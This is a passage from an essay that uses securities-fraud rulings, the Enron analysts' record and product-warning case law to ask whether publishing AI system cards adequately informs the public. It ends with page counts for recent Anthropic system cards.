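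Zillow argued that the KeyBanc report contained nothing new about its overpayments. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). It said the record suggested that the information was "not widely discussed or accessible" before the report, and that a company should not escape liability just because the truth was on an obscure web page.

In *Limitations of the "Truth on the Market" Defense*, Mustokoff and Mazzeo (2026), partners in a law firm that represents investors in such cases, interpret the ruling more broadly, as building on Shwartz's point that analysis of public facts can be news. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning was narrower. It relied on how few people had known about the overpayments and did not mention the Johnson & Johnson decision. The trial judge came closer to the broad view, accepting that a report built on public information can sometimes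 give the market new information.

Zillow objected to the decision on other grounds, arguing in a brief to the Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026) that the Ninth Circuit had approved the group of investors without asking whether the later news corrected the earlier statements. The Court declined to hear either company's case, rejecting *Johnson & Johnson v. San Diego County Employees Retirement Association* (2026) in April and *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) in October. Such refusals do not endorse the rulings below. A few weeks after the October refusal, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' suit (Law360, *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*).

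### Applying the standard to AI developers

A developer could not meet this standard just by putting a system card on its website. A credible reader would have to find the relevant passage and explain it to enough people to outweigh any reassurance the developer gave elsewhere, and the developer would have to prove that this had happened. A system card is much better organised than Johnson & Johnson's documents, and its summary may state the main dangers plainly. The comparison is closest for a result that appears only deep in the card, or that matters only when compared with a result from another card.

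A developer's public statements would count too. If an outside biologist concludes from a card that a model is more dangerous than the developer claims, and the chief executive dismisses this in an interview, the developer can hardly cite the biologist as proof that it informed the public. If the chief executive is right, the developer can defend its original claim as true and doesn't need to argue that someone else corrected it.

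Judges in these cases can also look at a share price to see whether a report changed what traders believed. There is no published daily measure of how well the public understands a model's risks. Opinion surveys are probably the nearest substitute, but they are slower and harder to interpret.

The larger limit of these rulings is that they cover only what a company owes to people who relied on a price. Farris said explicitly that someone who relied on a particular statement is in a different position. Suppose an investor reads Jobs's prediction and buys Apple shares because she thinks other traders have underestimated Lisa. The twenty sceptical articles those traders have read do not protect her, because she believed Jobs over the traders. She keeps her claim against Apple however well informed the market was. A person who takes a risk because a developer has said its model is safe is more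 like her than like an investor who pays the market price.

People exposed to a danger also lack the protection that Farris's cancelling errors give to investors. All investors buy at the same market price, so one investor's excessive pessimism helps offset another's excessive optimism. A hospital that takes excessive precautions against an AI-assisted cyberattack does nothing to protect another hospital that has taken none.

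In the talc case, new shareholders who had missed the Reuters report still benefited from the fall in the share price, but customers who had missed it and kept using the powder did not. In July 2018, before the report, a Missouri jury awarded $4.69 billion in a suit by women who said the powder had given them ovarian cancer. Their claims came under product liability law, which has its own rules on when a manufacturer may rely on someone else to give a warning.

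## Enron: public filings, professional analysts and a late warning

The truth-on-the-market defence depends on professionals reading what companies publish and acting on it. Enron, a Houston energy company that had moved into trading, was a favourable test of this. Fifteen analysts at major firms followed it, and they had training, good pay and regular contact with its managers. Ten of them were still recommending the shares less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It was then the largest American company ever to have done so, and thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings.

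### What Enron disclosed

Some of Enron's problems came from partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Enron sold assets to these partnerships and made deals with entities created for those transactions. Accounting rules let Enron keep such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an outside investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital, but some of the entities didn't meet these conditions.

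Enron mentioned the partnerships in note 16 to the accounts in its annual report for 2000. It told investors that it had dealt with partnerships run by "a senior officer of Enron", on terms that management considered reasonable. It had recorded about $500 million of revenue from contracts meant to protect it against losses on its investments, and had made $67 million by selling the partnerships unused fibre-optic cable.

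The note did not name Fastow, although the proxy statement, a separate document for shareholders, did. Enron also did not explain that the entities protecting it against losses would have to pay with Enron's own shares. To use invented figures, an entity holding 10 million Enron shares at $80 has $800 million, enough to keep a promise to cover up to $500 million of losses. If the shares fall to $40, it has only $400 million and cannot cover the full $500 million when Enron needs it. A careful reader could have suspected this problem, because Enron listed its own shares among the assets it had given the entities. But Enron did not disclose a promise to compensate the partnership's investors if the cable lost value.

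Elsewhere in the annual report, Enron warned that some contracts could fall due early if its share price or credit rating dropped, but it omitted the amount, which was almost $4 billion. Investigators later alleged that it had also disguised $7–8 billion of loans as commodity trades. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, concluded that the annual report contained warning signs, but that nobody could have detected much of the fraud just by reading it.

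### Fifteen analysts

The Senate staff set the analysts' ratings beside the news.

| Date in 2001 | News | Analysts rating the shares "buy" or "strong buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | The shares have been falling all year | 13 of 15 |
| 17 October | The Wall Street Journal reports on Fastow's partnerships, a day after Enron announces a $1 billion charge | 15 of 15 |
| 24 October | Fastow leaves the post | 12 of 15 |
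| 31 October | Enron announces a formal SEC investigation | 10 of 15 |
| 8 November | Enron says it will correct more than four years of accounts | 10 of 15 |
| 28 November | Enron's debt loses its safe rating and a rescue merger collapses | 4 of 15 |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy | 1 of 15 |

The share price was a better warning than the analysts were. It fell from $84 at the start of January to about $25 at the end of September, before the scandal broke. The whole market was falling too, so doubts about Enron explain only part of the drop. Someone who bought in September paid 70% less than a buyer in January but still lost nearly everything, because the shares had fallen to 36 cents by the close on 29 November.

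Analysts' full reports went to clients, while the public mostly saw a rating, a target price and a profit forecast. In 2001 about two-thirds of these ratings were "buy" and fewer than 2% were "sell". According to the Senate staff, market insiders knew how to discount these ratings, but most small investors did not.

### The early doubters

In September 2000, more than a year before Enron collapsed, the reporter Jonathan Weil questioned its profits in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. When Enron signed a long contract to supply gas, it immediately recorded all the profit it expected from the deal. Many contracts had no market price, so Enron relied on its own estimates. Weil pointed out that much of the reported profit was therefore not cash.

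James Chanos, who ran the investment firm Kynikos Associates, read the article, studied Enron and began selling its shares short that November. The price stayed between about $70 and $80 until February, so the bet took months to become profitable. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in Fortune whether Enron was overpriced, and reported that even financial professionals who admired the company could not work out how it made money. In May an independent research firm, Off Wall Street, told its clients that the shares were worth half their price of nearly $60. It had noticed Fastow's partnerships in the filings and calculated that the cable sale helped Enron beat its profit forecast.

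Weil's article ran in a regional edition and would hardly have met Judge Farris's standard of "intensity and credibility". But the doubts did reach some of the analysts. Chanos met two of them early in 2001 and later testified that one had called Enron a "trust me" story. Both analysts told the Senate committee that they had based their views on the strength of Enron's core business. One of them, Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston, also knew Off Wall Street's objections and thought them easy to answer. Launer kept Credit Suisse's highest rating on Enron until 29 November.

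### Pay, access and difficulty

Investment banks judged their analysts partly by the other business they helped bring in, and bonuses could make up more than three-quarters of an analyst's pay. Enron was a valuable customer that made about 30 securities offerings in 2000 and 2001. According to an internal memo at the bank Merrill Lynch, Enron threatened in 1998 to withhold business because of a poor rating. The analyst responsible soon left, and a replacement raised the rating at once.

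The clearest evidence about pay comes from New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer's investigation of Merrill's internet analysts. In private emails, the analysts called shares they were recommending "a piece of junk" and worse. After their leader, Henry Blodget, told the bank that the group had worked on 52 banking deals worth $115 million, his minimum cash bonus rose from $3 million to $12 million. The four Enron analysts who testified denied that banking business had influenced them. The Senate staff had no comparable emails from them, so its case on this point rests largely on their incentives.

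Companies could also make a critic's job harder by refusing to take questions or return calls. Since 2000 an SEC rule had barred companies from giving important information only to favoured analysts, but companies could still give those analysts smaller details. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told another Senate committee of a survey in which 61% of analysts reported retaliation for negative research, such as a pay cut or a threat of dismissal.

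Even a willing critic would have struggled to understand how Enron made its money. An analyst at the credit rating agency S&P told McLean, "If you figure it out, let me know". The company's list of affiliates ran to more than 50 pages, and Enron refused to explain where its profits came from, comparing the details to Coca-Cola's secret formula.

The rating agencies, which judge whether companies can repay their debts, help separate these causes. They did no investment banking, although companies pay for their own ratings. The law also let them receive confidential information that Enron could not give to analysts without making it public. Yet Moody's and Fitch told the Senate staff that they had not fully understood the note on the partnerships. S&P assumed the note referred to other entities and did not read the proxy statement. When Enron refused to say how much its trading business earned,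 all three agencies accepted this, though they could have threatened to withdraw their ratings. They classed Enron's debt as a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy. Private access to an AI developer's evidence would likewise be of little use to an evaluator who did not press for what was missing.

### Failed gatekeepers or poor readers

In *Understanding Enron* (2002), Coffee blamed the failure mainly on incentives. The paper described auditors, analysts and rating agencies as gatekeepers, professionals who lend their reputation to a company so that investors will trust it. An auditor with many clients should have little reason to risk that reputation to please one of them. But Coffee argued that in the 1990s lawsuits against gatekeepers had become less of a threat, while going along with a client had become more profitable. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, fits this account.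 It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting.

In *Open Secrets* (2007), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell distinguished a puzzle, which a missing fact would solve, from a mystery, where the facts are plentiful but hard to interpret. He thought Enron was closer to a mystery, since Weil had worked from public filings. The law professor Jonathan Macey had argued in *A Pox on Both Your Houses* (2003) that disclosure also depends on intermediaries who can interpret it.

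Howard Schilit, an accounting analyst, gave this view some support at a Senate hearing. He had read Enron's financial statements for an hour the night before and filled three pages with warnings. But Enron had already collapsed by then, and warnings are much easier to find in hindsight. Chanos and Off Wall Street are better evidence because they reached their conclusions before the collapse, using the same public documents as the other analysts.

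But they had concluded that the shares were overpriced, which is much easier to establish than fraud. An investor could sell because Enron's profits made no sense, without knowing about the secret promises behind them. Gladwell and Macey are right that the filings justified distrust, but the filings did not contain enough information to show what Enron had done.

### Separating research from banking

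Merrill settled with Spitzer in May 2002 for $100 million. In April 2003, ten of the largest investment firms reached a broader settlement of about $1.4 billion with the SEC, Spitzer and other regulators. The firms agreed that bankers would have no say in analysts' pay or in which companies analysts covered, and that analysts would stop joining bankers' sales pitches. They also had to buy independent research for their customers for five years.

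These terms addressed the conflict over pay more directly than the other problems. They did not make accounts easier to read or require companies to return critics' calls. They also put the funding for research at risk. The Senate staff had already noted a concern that research departments might not survive without banking revenue, and few small investors could afford independent research.

### What one more analyst adds

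Analysts tend to forecast higher profits than companies go on to earn. In *Competition and Bias*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) measured how the number of analysts covering a company affects this bias. Analysts prefer to cover companies they like, so comparing companies with many and few analysts would be misleading. Instead, they studied 15 mergers between brokerage firms from 1980 to 2005. When both firms had an analyst on the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one. This affected 948 stocks, which they compared with similar, unaffected stocks.

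The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. On a $40 share, that is 6 cents of annual profit, on top of a typical overestimate of about $1.08. The effect also appeared among analysts at firms that had not merged, so the merged firms' choice of which analyst to keep does not fully explain it. The effect was much larger for companies that had been covered by five or fewer analysts.

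One explanation is that each extra analyst adds a chance of finding someone the company cannot influence. Suppose each analyst independently has a 10% chance of being such a person. With five analysts, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and losing an analyst lowers it to 34%. With 21 analysts, losing one lowers it only from 89% to 88%. One independent analyst can be enough to get bad news reported. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at a smaller firm, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt, and others among the more than twenty analysts covering the bank then reported the same bad news.

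The same calculation gives a 79% chance that at least one of the fifteen analysts covering Enron was independent, but it assumes that each analyst's independence is unrelated to the others'. Many of these analysts worked for banks that wanted Enron's business. If all the analysts share a reason to stay positive, adding more of the same kind hardly improves the odds.

### Who exposes fraud

Enron could still be an unusual case. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and left out those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They read roughly 800 news items per case to find who first brought the fraud to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own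 management or board. The percentages are shares of those 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | A profit if the shares fell |
| Analysts | About 14% | No better chance of promotion, but a lower risk of demotion |
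| Journalists | 13% | A better chance of moving to a better job |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% | Unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half lost the client within about a year, against about 15% of auditors who had missed a fraud |
| The SEC | 7% | Unknown |

Analysts therefore do catch some frauds, and judging them by Enron alone would understate their record. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger penalties, the journalists' share rose to 24%. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron. Their study can't show how many frauds each group missed, because it covers only frauds that were exposed. It may also undercount employees, because some could have secretly tipped off a reporter.

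Employees were more likely to expose fraud when they could earn money by doing so. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such claims are most common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. An AI developer's employee who exposed a danger to the public would receive no reward under the False Claims Act unless the company had also defrauded the government.

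## Product warnings: when telling a doctor or buyer counts as telling the user

Market prices don't protect people who breathe asbestos dust, so US product liability law generally requires companies to warn the people who use their products. But a company can sometimes meet that duty by warning someone else. Courts have debated since the 1960s when this is enough, mainly in cases about chemicals, asbestos, drugs and vaccines.

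### The warehouseman who got no warning

William Webb worked as a warehouseman and truck driver for a company that sold pipes. Between 1969 and 1979 he handled Transite, an asbestos cement pipe that left a dusty residue. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer or that he should wear a respirator. In January 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos.

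Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest American manufacturer of asbestos products, had made the Transite pipe. A broker called Special Electric had arranged some of the company's asbestos supplies during the 1970s. It took a commission on shipments of crocidolite, the most dangerous kind of asbestos, from a South African mine, but never handled the material itself. The formula for Transite did not include crocidolite, but Johns-Manville recycled scraps of other products into the pipe, so traces got in.

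Webb and his wife sued, and a jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn. It assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville about asbestos. Johns-Manville had known of the health hazards since the 1930s and had its own research department. Even the Webbs' expert witness knew of no American company that understood asbestos better. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, but an appeals court reversed that decision. The California Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), which also settled when a supplier in California may leave the warning to its buyer.

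### When a supplier may rely on its buyer

The court adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule from the Restatements, summaries of American law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. The rule has two parts, and the supplier has to prove both.

1. The supplier adequately warned its immediate buyer, or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
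2. The supplier actually and reasonably relied on that buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

California already had a simpler defence for when the injured person is the expert. In 2008 the same court ruled against an air-conditioning technician who was hurt when he heated a pipe containing leftover refrigerant, which gave off a harmful gas. Technicians had known of this danger for decades, and he held the highest certification available, so the manufacturer did not have to warn him. His training was meant to protect him directly, whereas Johns-Manville's knowledge could protect Webb only if the company acted on it.

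Whether a supplier's reliance was reasonable depends mainly on three factors. One is the gravity of the risk, meaning how bad and how likely the harm is. Suppose a buyer's warnings reach 95% of the 10,000 people who will use a product. The supplier can reasonably rely on those warnings if the product gives unwarned users a mild rash, but if it kills one in ten of them, 50 of the 500 unwarned people will die. The California Supreme Court said that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to take extra steps, such as asking the buyer how it warns its customers.

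Another factor is how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on. This depends on what the buyer knows, its reputation for care, and whether it is willing and able to reach users. Its financial interests also matter, because a manufacturer that buys an ingredient may keep quiet about its risks if a warning would make the finished product harder to sell. A buyer's own legal duty to warn helps the supplier, since people may generally assume that others will obey the law. But a supplier cannot rely on that assumption if it knows of facts suggesting a substantial risk that the buyer will not warn users.

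The remaining factor is whether the supplier itself could have warned users effectively. A company that sells packaged goods can print a warning on the package, but one that delivers chemicals by tank truck often does not know who will use them. Earlier California courts had treated this factor as the main question. In 1971, for example, one excused a supplier of sulphuric acid after a drain cleaner containing it injured someone, because the supplier had no control over how another company mixed, packaged or marketed the cleaner. After *Webb*, the difficulty of reaching users counts in the supplier's favour but does not decide the case.

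In a 1990 case, a manufacturer of ski bindings met the standard by warning a rental shop. The manufacturer knew that its bindings did not work properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told the shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat the boots, but did not warn individual skiers. When a binding failed to release during a fall, the injured skier sued. The court ruled that the manufacturer had met its duty. The manufacturer had no effective way to reach skiers, and the shop had a legal duty to warn its customers and could be liable to them. The shop could also treat the boots, so a skier could be safe without hearing about the problem.

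### Why an expert buyer was not enough

Special Electric had a much weaker case. It had never asked the jury to consider this defence, which may have been reason enough to reject it. The evidence also conflicted on whether it had warned Johns-Manville consistently. Johns-Manville required a caution label on every bag of asbestos, but the general supervisor of its Long Beach plant remembered no such labels on the bags of crocidolite until the early 1980s.

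Special Electric replied that Johns-Manville didn't need a warning. But the trial evidence showed only that Johns-Manville knew asbestos was dangerous in general, not that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least one Special Electric salesman had been telling customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. Judge Farris had found that traders' knowledge of Apple's Twiggy drive was similarly incomplete.

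Even if Johns-Manville had known everything about crocidolite, Special Electric would still have needed a reason to expect it to warn others. The Restatement's test is whether there is reasonable assurance that "the information will reach those whose safety depends on their having it". Special Electric offered no evidence that it had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not warned its own workers about asbestos before the mid-1970s. The jury could reasonably conclude from this that Johns-Manville was unlikely to warn a truck driver at another firm.

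Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, agreed that Special Electric should lose but objected to the part of the majority's new rule that would let a supplier skip warning a buyer who merely should have known of the danger. She would have required the supplier either to warn the buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. Warning a direct buyer costs almost nothing, since the supplier can put the warning in the sales contract or on the packaging. She also pointed out that each company in the supply chain could stay silent on the assumption that the next one ought to know already.

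She used Johns-Manville to show that a buyer's general expertise can be misleading. The company mined asbestos in Quebec, but it was chrysotile, a less dangerous kind, and mesothelioma caused only about 0.4% of deaths among the miners and millers there. Experts estimated that crocidolite was anywhere from 5 to 800 times more dangerous than chrysotile. The company research that a former employee described at the trial concerned product development. An outsider could easily have taken the mining and research as proof that Johns-Manville understood crocidolite.

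The majority answered that a seller need not tell a buyer what the buyer already knows. That is true, but the seller often has to guess what the buyer knows, and a wrong guess can lead to deaths, while an unnecessary warning only wastes a sheet of paper. Cantil-Sakauye has the better argument on this point. She also doubted the majority's remark that suppliers of raw materials probably cannot reach the final users. The most recent case the majority cited on this was 15 years old, and information technology had since made it easier to identify and contact a product's users.

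### Prescription drugs and the doctor's judgment

Courts are easier on the manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices. Under the learned intermediary rule, the manufacturer must warn the doctor, not the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) explained that in California, the duty to inform the patient passes to the doctor once the manufacturer has adequately warned the doctor. If the doctor then says nothing, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer. The manufacturer doesn't have to warn doctors of risks the medical profession already knows.

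| | Sophisticated intermediary rule | Learned intermediary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Raw materials and other hazardous goods | Prescription drugs and many medical devices |
| Intermediary | The buyer | The patient's doctor |
| What the company must do | Warn the buyer or sell to one that knows of the danger, and reasonably rely on it to warn users | Warn the doctor adequately |
| If the intermediary tells users nothing | The company is still liable if it had no good reason to rely on the buyer | The company is not liable, but the doctor may be |
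| Burden of proof | The company must show that it met both parts of the rule | The patient must show that the warning to the doctor was inadequate and that this caused the injury |

A drug company that warns doctors doesn't have to investigate whether each one talks to patients. The standard explanation comes from Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently. A doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and can weigh the benefits against the dangers for that person. Wisdom called this "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

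A doctor can combine the manufacturer's warning with knowledge of the patient. The manufacturer can say that a drug causes bleeding in one patient in a thousand, but the doctor may know that a particular patient already takes a blood thinner. Courts have also worried that patients who read a technical warning on their own might be frightened into refusing a treatment they need.

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) reported that almost every American jurisdiction had adopted the rule. The exceptions arose where the doctor's individual judgment was missing or seemed less important.

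### Vaccination without a doctor

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he showed symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The vaccine contained live virus, which could cause polio in rare cases.

Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had estimated the risk at less than one case per million doses, concentrated among adults. The manufacturer, Wyeth, printed extracts from the Surgeon General's report on a leaflet packed with each bottle of 100 doses. Its salesman, John Franklin, read about the risk in a newspaper and told the Idaho medical society organising the clinics. The society decided to go ahead and include adults.

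West Yellowstone had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. He did not read the leaflet, and neither Franklin nor the medical society told him about the risk. Patients never saw the bottles. The posters urged people to "KO Polio" without mentioning any danger, and local newspapers assured readers that the vaccine was safe for everyone. Davis testified that the campaign had convinced him it was his civic duty to take part.

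Judge Merrill (1968), in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, agreed that a warning to the prescribing doctor is ordinarily enough. But at the clinic where Davis was vaccinated, no doctor had weighed the risk for any individual. The medical society had decided that vaccination was worthwhile for the population, and Merrill held that neither Wyeth nor the society could make that choice for Davis. Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached him, "either by giving warning itself or by obligating the purchaser to give warning". It could have used posters, advertisements, spoken warnings or a form for people to read and sign. Wyeth had helped set up the clinics and knew they made no arrangements to warn people. The court ordered a new trial, at which a jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine had caused Davis's illness.

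Judge Hamlin dissented. In his view, warning an organisation of doctors was enough, because Wyeth had told the medical society about the Surgeon General's report and put the relevant passages in every package, and the society was in charge of the programme. However, the patients in West Yellowstone did not benefit from the society's medical expertise. The society had used it to decide whether to hold the clinics, then left the patients with a pharmacist who did not know there was a warning to pass on.

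Merrill's assessment of the risk is more doubtful. He accepted that some dangers are too small to require a warning, but thought Davis had faced a real choice. The Surgeon General had predicted about 0.9 cases of paralytic polio per million people over 20 in 1962, so Merrill considered going without the vaccine about as risky as taking it. David Friedman, in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, criticises this comparison. The 0.9 figure covered only one year, whereas a vaccine can protect someone for many years. At a constant rate, thirty years without protection would carry a risk of about 27 per million. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because polio was becoming rarer and this vaccine worked against only one of the three types of virus, but it still suggests that vaccination was a better choice than Merrill thought. If so, there was less reason to require a warning, though Merrill's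 reasoning about who must receive one is unaffected.

*Reyes* concerned Anita Reyes, who was eight months old in May 1970 when a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave her Wyeth's polio vaccine. About two weeks later she fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. The nurse, Lenore Wiley, testified that she had read Wyeth's directions but that nurses at the clinic did not pass the warnings on to families. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state of Texas from liability but did not mention any danger.

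Wyeth argued that this case was different from *Davis* because the parents had asked for the vaccine, a nurse had given it, and Wyeth had not helped to run the clinic or known that no doctor would be involved. Wisdom thought the first two differences irrelevant, because there had still been no individual medical judgment. He accepted that the result might have been different if Wyeth had had no reason to expect that the vaccine would be given without a doctor. But one of Wyeth's own witnesses, the epidemiologist Neal Nathanson, had testified that the industry knew that the great majority of people received the vaccine in mass programmes or in county clinics staffed partly by volunteers. Wyeth therefore had to warn the parents or make sure that the Texas health department did.

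Wyeth also argued that the vaccine had not caused Anita's illness. There was a polio outbreak in the county at the time, and the company's experts thought she had probably caught a wild strain. The jury disagreed and awarded $200,000. Judge Wisdom presumed that her parents would have acted on a warning. They had an alternative, since an expert for the family testified that some local paediatricians had begun giving infants a killed-virus vaccine first to build up their resistance.

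In one case the pharmacist never read the warning, and in the other the nurse read it but did not pass it on. Courts held Wyeth responsible in both cases because it knew, or should have known, how its vaccine reached people. The Restatement now includes a similar exception, which requires a manufacturer to warn the patient when it has reason to know that health workers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

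### Advertising to patients

Women who sued Wyeth over Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor places under the skin of the upper arm, said the company began a large campaign for it in 1991. Wyeth advertised on television and in magazines such as Glamour and Cosmopolitan. The women said the advertisements praised Norplant's convenience but mentioned none of its dangers, including pain and permanent scarring from its removal. They cited a study in which a third of women had difficulty with removal and 40% felt pain. Wyeth answered that its duty was to warn their doctors.

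In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, Justice O'Hern (1999) ruled for a 5–2 majority of New Jersey's highest court that a manufacturer that advertises a drug to patients must also warn them properly. He listed four reasons for the usual rule and argued that such advertising removes all but possibly the last.

- Courts do not want to interfere between doctor and patient, but advertising already does so by encouraging patients to ask for a drug by name.
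- Doctors are in a better position to explain the risks, but they often have little time to do it. In a 1997 government survey of 1,000 patients, only a third said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects.
- Manufacturers have no effective way to reach patients, but in 1998 they spent $1.3 billion on advertising to them.
- The information is too complicated for patients.

The new duty was fairly limited, and a manufacturer that followed the federal rules for drug advertisements would normally have met it. A doctor who failed to warn a patient could still be liable, and a jury could divide the fault between the doctor and the manufacturer. Justice Pollock, dissenting, thought the state legislature had already settled the matter in a statute that measures drug warnings by what a doctor needs to know.

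O'Hern's argument is strongest on the manufacturer's ability to communicate. A company that can afford to advertise a drug's convenience to millions of women can hardly claim that it cannot warn them about its dangers. But women who see an advertisement still have to go through a doctor, unlike patients at the vaccination clinics. O'Hern admitted that Norplant was probably not the best example, because only a doctor could implant it. Birth-control pills fit the argument better. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts required pill manufacturers to warn women directly, reasoning that a woman often chooses the pill herself and may see a doctor about it only once a year.

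Other courts were slow to follow New Jersey. A federal appeals court had already applied the ordinary rule to Norplant under Texas law, and in 2007 Shook, Hardy & Bacon still described *Perez* as the only decision of its kind. The exception for advertising therefore has much less support than the one for mass vaccination.

### The patient's own decision

Michelle Himes's severe depression had grown worse despite at least nine drugs. A doctor recommended electroconvulsive therapy, which sends an electric current through the brain to cause a seizure, and treated her 26 times. She said she was told only of short-term memory loss but suffered permanent brain damage and amnesia. She sued Somatics, the manufacturer of the machine, for failing to warn her doctor that this could happen.

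Somatics accepted, for the sake of argument, that its machine had injured Himes and that its warning had been inadequate. It said she should still lose because her doctor would have recommended the treatment even after a stronger warning. A federal trial judge agreed. The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether the doctor's decision was all that mattered.

Writing for a unanimous court, Groban held that a patient can win even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment, by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused. Doctors must tell patients about the risks because patients have the right to decide, and there would be no point in telling them if only the doctor's opinion counted. On this view, the learned intermediary rule exists to help patients make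 an informed choice with the benefit of the doctor's expertise.

The test depends on what a prudent person would have decided, because almost anyone who has been injured will say afterwards that they would have refused. It still takes personal circumstances into account. Groban gave the example of a man, already largely paralysed, who depended on his arms and shoulders to move around. A prudent person in his place might refuse a shoulder procedure that could tear a tendon, even if most patients would accept it. But Groban thought it might be rare for a prudent person to refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor considered necessary to save the patient's life.

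Himes also argued that Somatics had to warn her directly once it had failed to warn her doctor. Groban rejected this, holding that the duty to warn the doctor does not become a duty to warn the patient, although the patient can still sue over the harm. In *Michelle Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (August 2024), the Ninth Circuit sent her claims back to the trial judge to reconsider under the new test.

Such claims remain hard to win. In another case, Jeffrey Thelen, who had nearly 100 of these treatments, persuaded a jury that Somatics had failed to warn about the risks. But the jury did not find that this failure had caused his injuries, according to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents patients. Somatics won again on appeal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *ECT Patient's Bid to Revive Brain Damage Suit Fails at 11th Cir* (2025).

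Groban left open what happens when a doctor would never have read a better warning. A federal judge in California answered that in a September 2024 case about an orthopaedic implant. The surgeon could not recall relying on any document or statement from the manufacturer, so the judge ruled that a stronger warning would have made no difference, and the patient lost. Steven Boranian, who writes for a blog about defending such cases, welcomed the ruling and could not see how a warning could affect someone who doesn't read warnings. The causal reasoning is sound, but it has the awkward result that the less attention a doctor pays to a manufacturer's warnings, the harder it is for a patient to hold the manufacturer responsible for a bad one. Wyeth, by contrast, gained nothing when Davis's pharmacist ignored the leaflet, because its duty was to get a warning to Davis himself.

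### What both rules take for granted

In all these cases, the company could identify the intermediary. The binding manufacturer knew which shop it had told, and Special Electric knew that its crocidolite was going to Johns-Manville. A drug company may not know every doctor by name, but it knows that a doctor must write each prescription. A company that knows its intermediary can ask about its practices, stop supplying it, or require it to warn users as a condition of sale. Merrill expected Wyeth to impose that condition on the Idaho medical society.

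The intermediary is also connected to the person at risk. A doctor sees the patient before treatment, and a rental shop hands over the skis. Johns-Manville never met Webb, but it made the pipe he carried and could have labeled it. In each case the warning can come with the product or treatment and reach people while they can still protect themselves. But the pharmacist and the nurse dealt just as directly with the people they vaccinated and didn't warn them.

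Finally, the intermediary normally has a legal duty to pass the warning on. Doctors must tell patients about the risks of a treatment, and manufacturers must warn their customers about the dangers of their products. The California Supreme Court treated this duty as a strong reason to rely on a buyer, but not as a strict requirement. The duty gives the intermediary a reason to speak and gives an injured person someone to hold responsible if it doesn't. The Webb jury, for example, put nearly half the fault on Johns-Manville. By contrast, a journalist who reads a system card and decides not to write about it has broken no duty to the people it concerns.

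## Journalists, academics and commentators reading AI system cards

No law requires anyone outside a developer to read its system cards. The journalists, academics and commentators who do usually have only the published text to work from.

### Sixteen hours for one document

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, is 319 pages long. Reading it at three minutes a page takes about 16 hours, and that pace rarely leaves time to check the test results. Anthropic's September card for the 5.1 models has at least 210 pages, which adds at least another ten and a half hours.

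| Subject | Pages in June | Pages in September |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under the company's catastrophic-risk policy, including weapons and automated AI research | 42 | 31 |
| Skill at cyberattacks | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias | 18 | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of models that carry out tasks on their own | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
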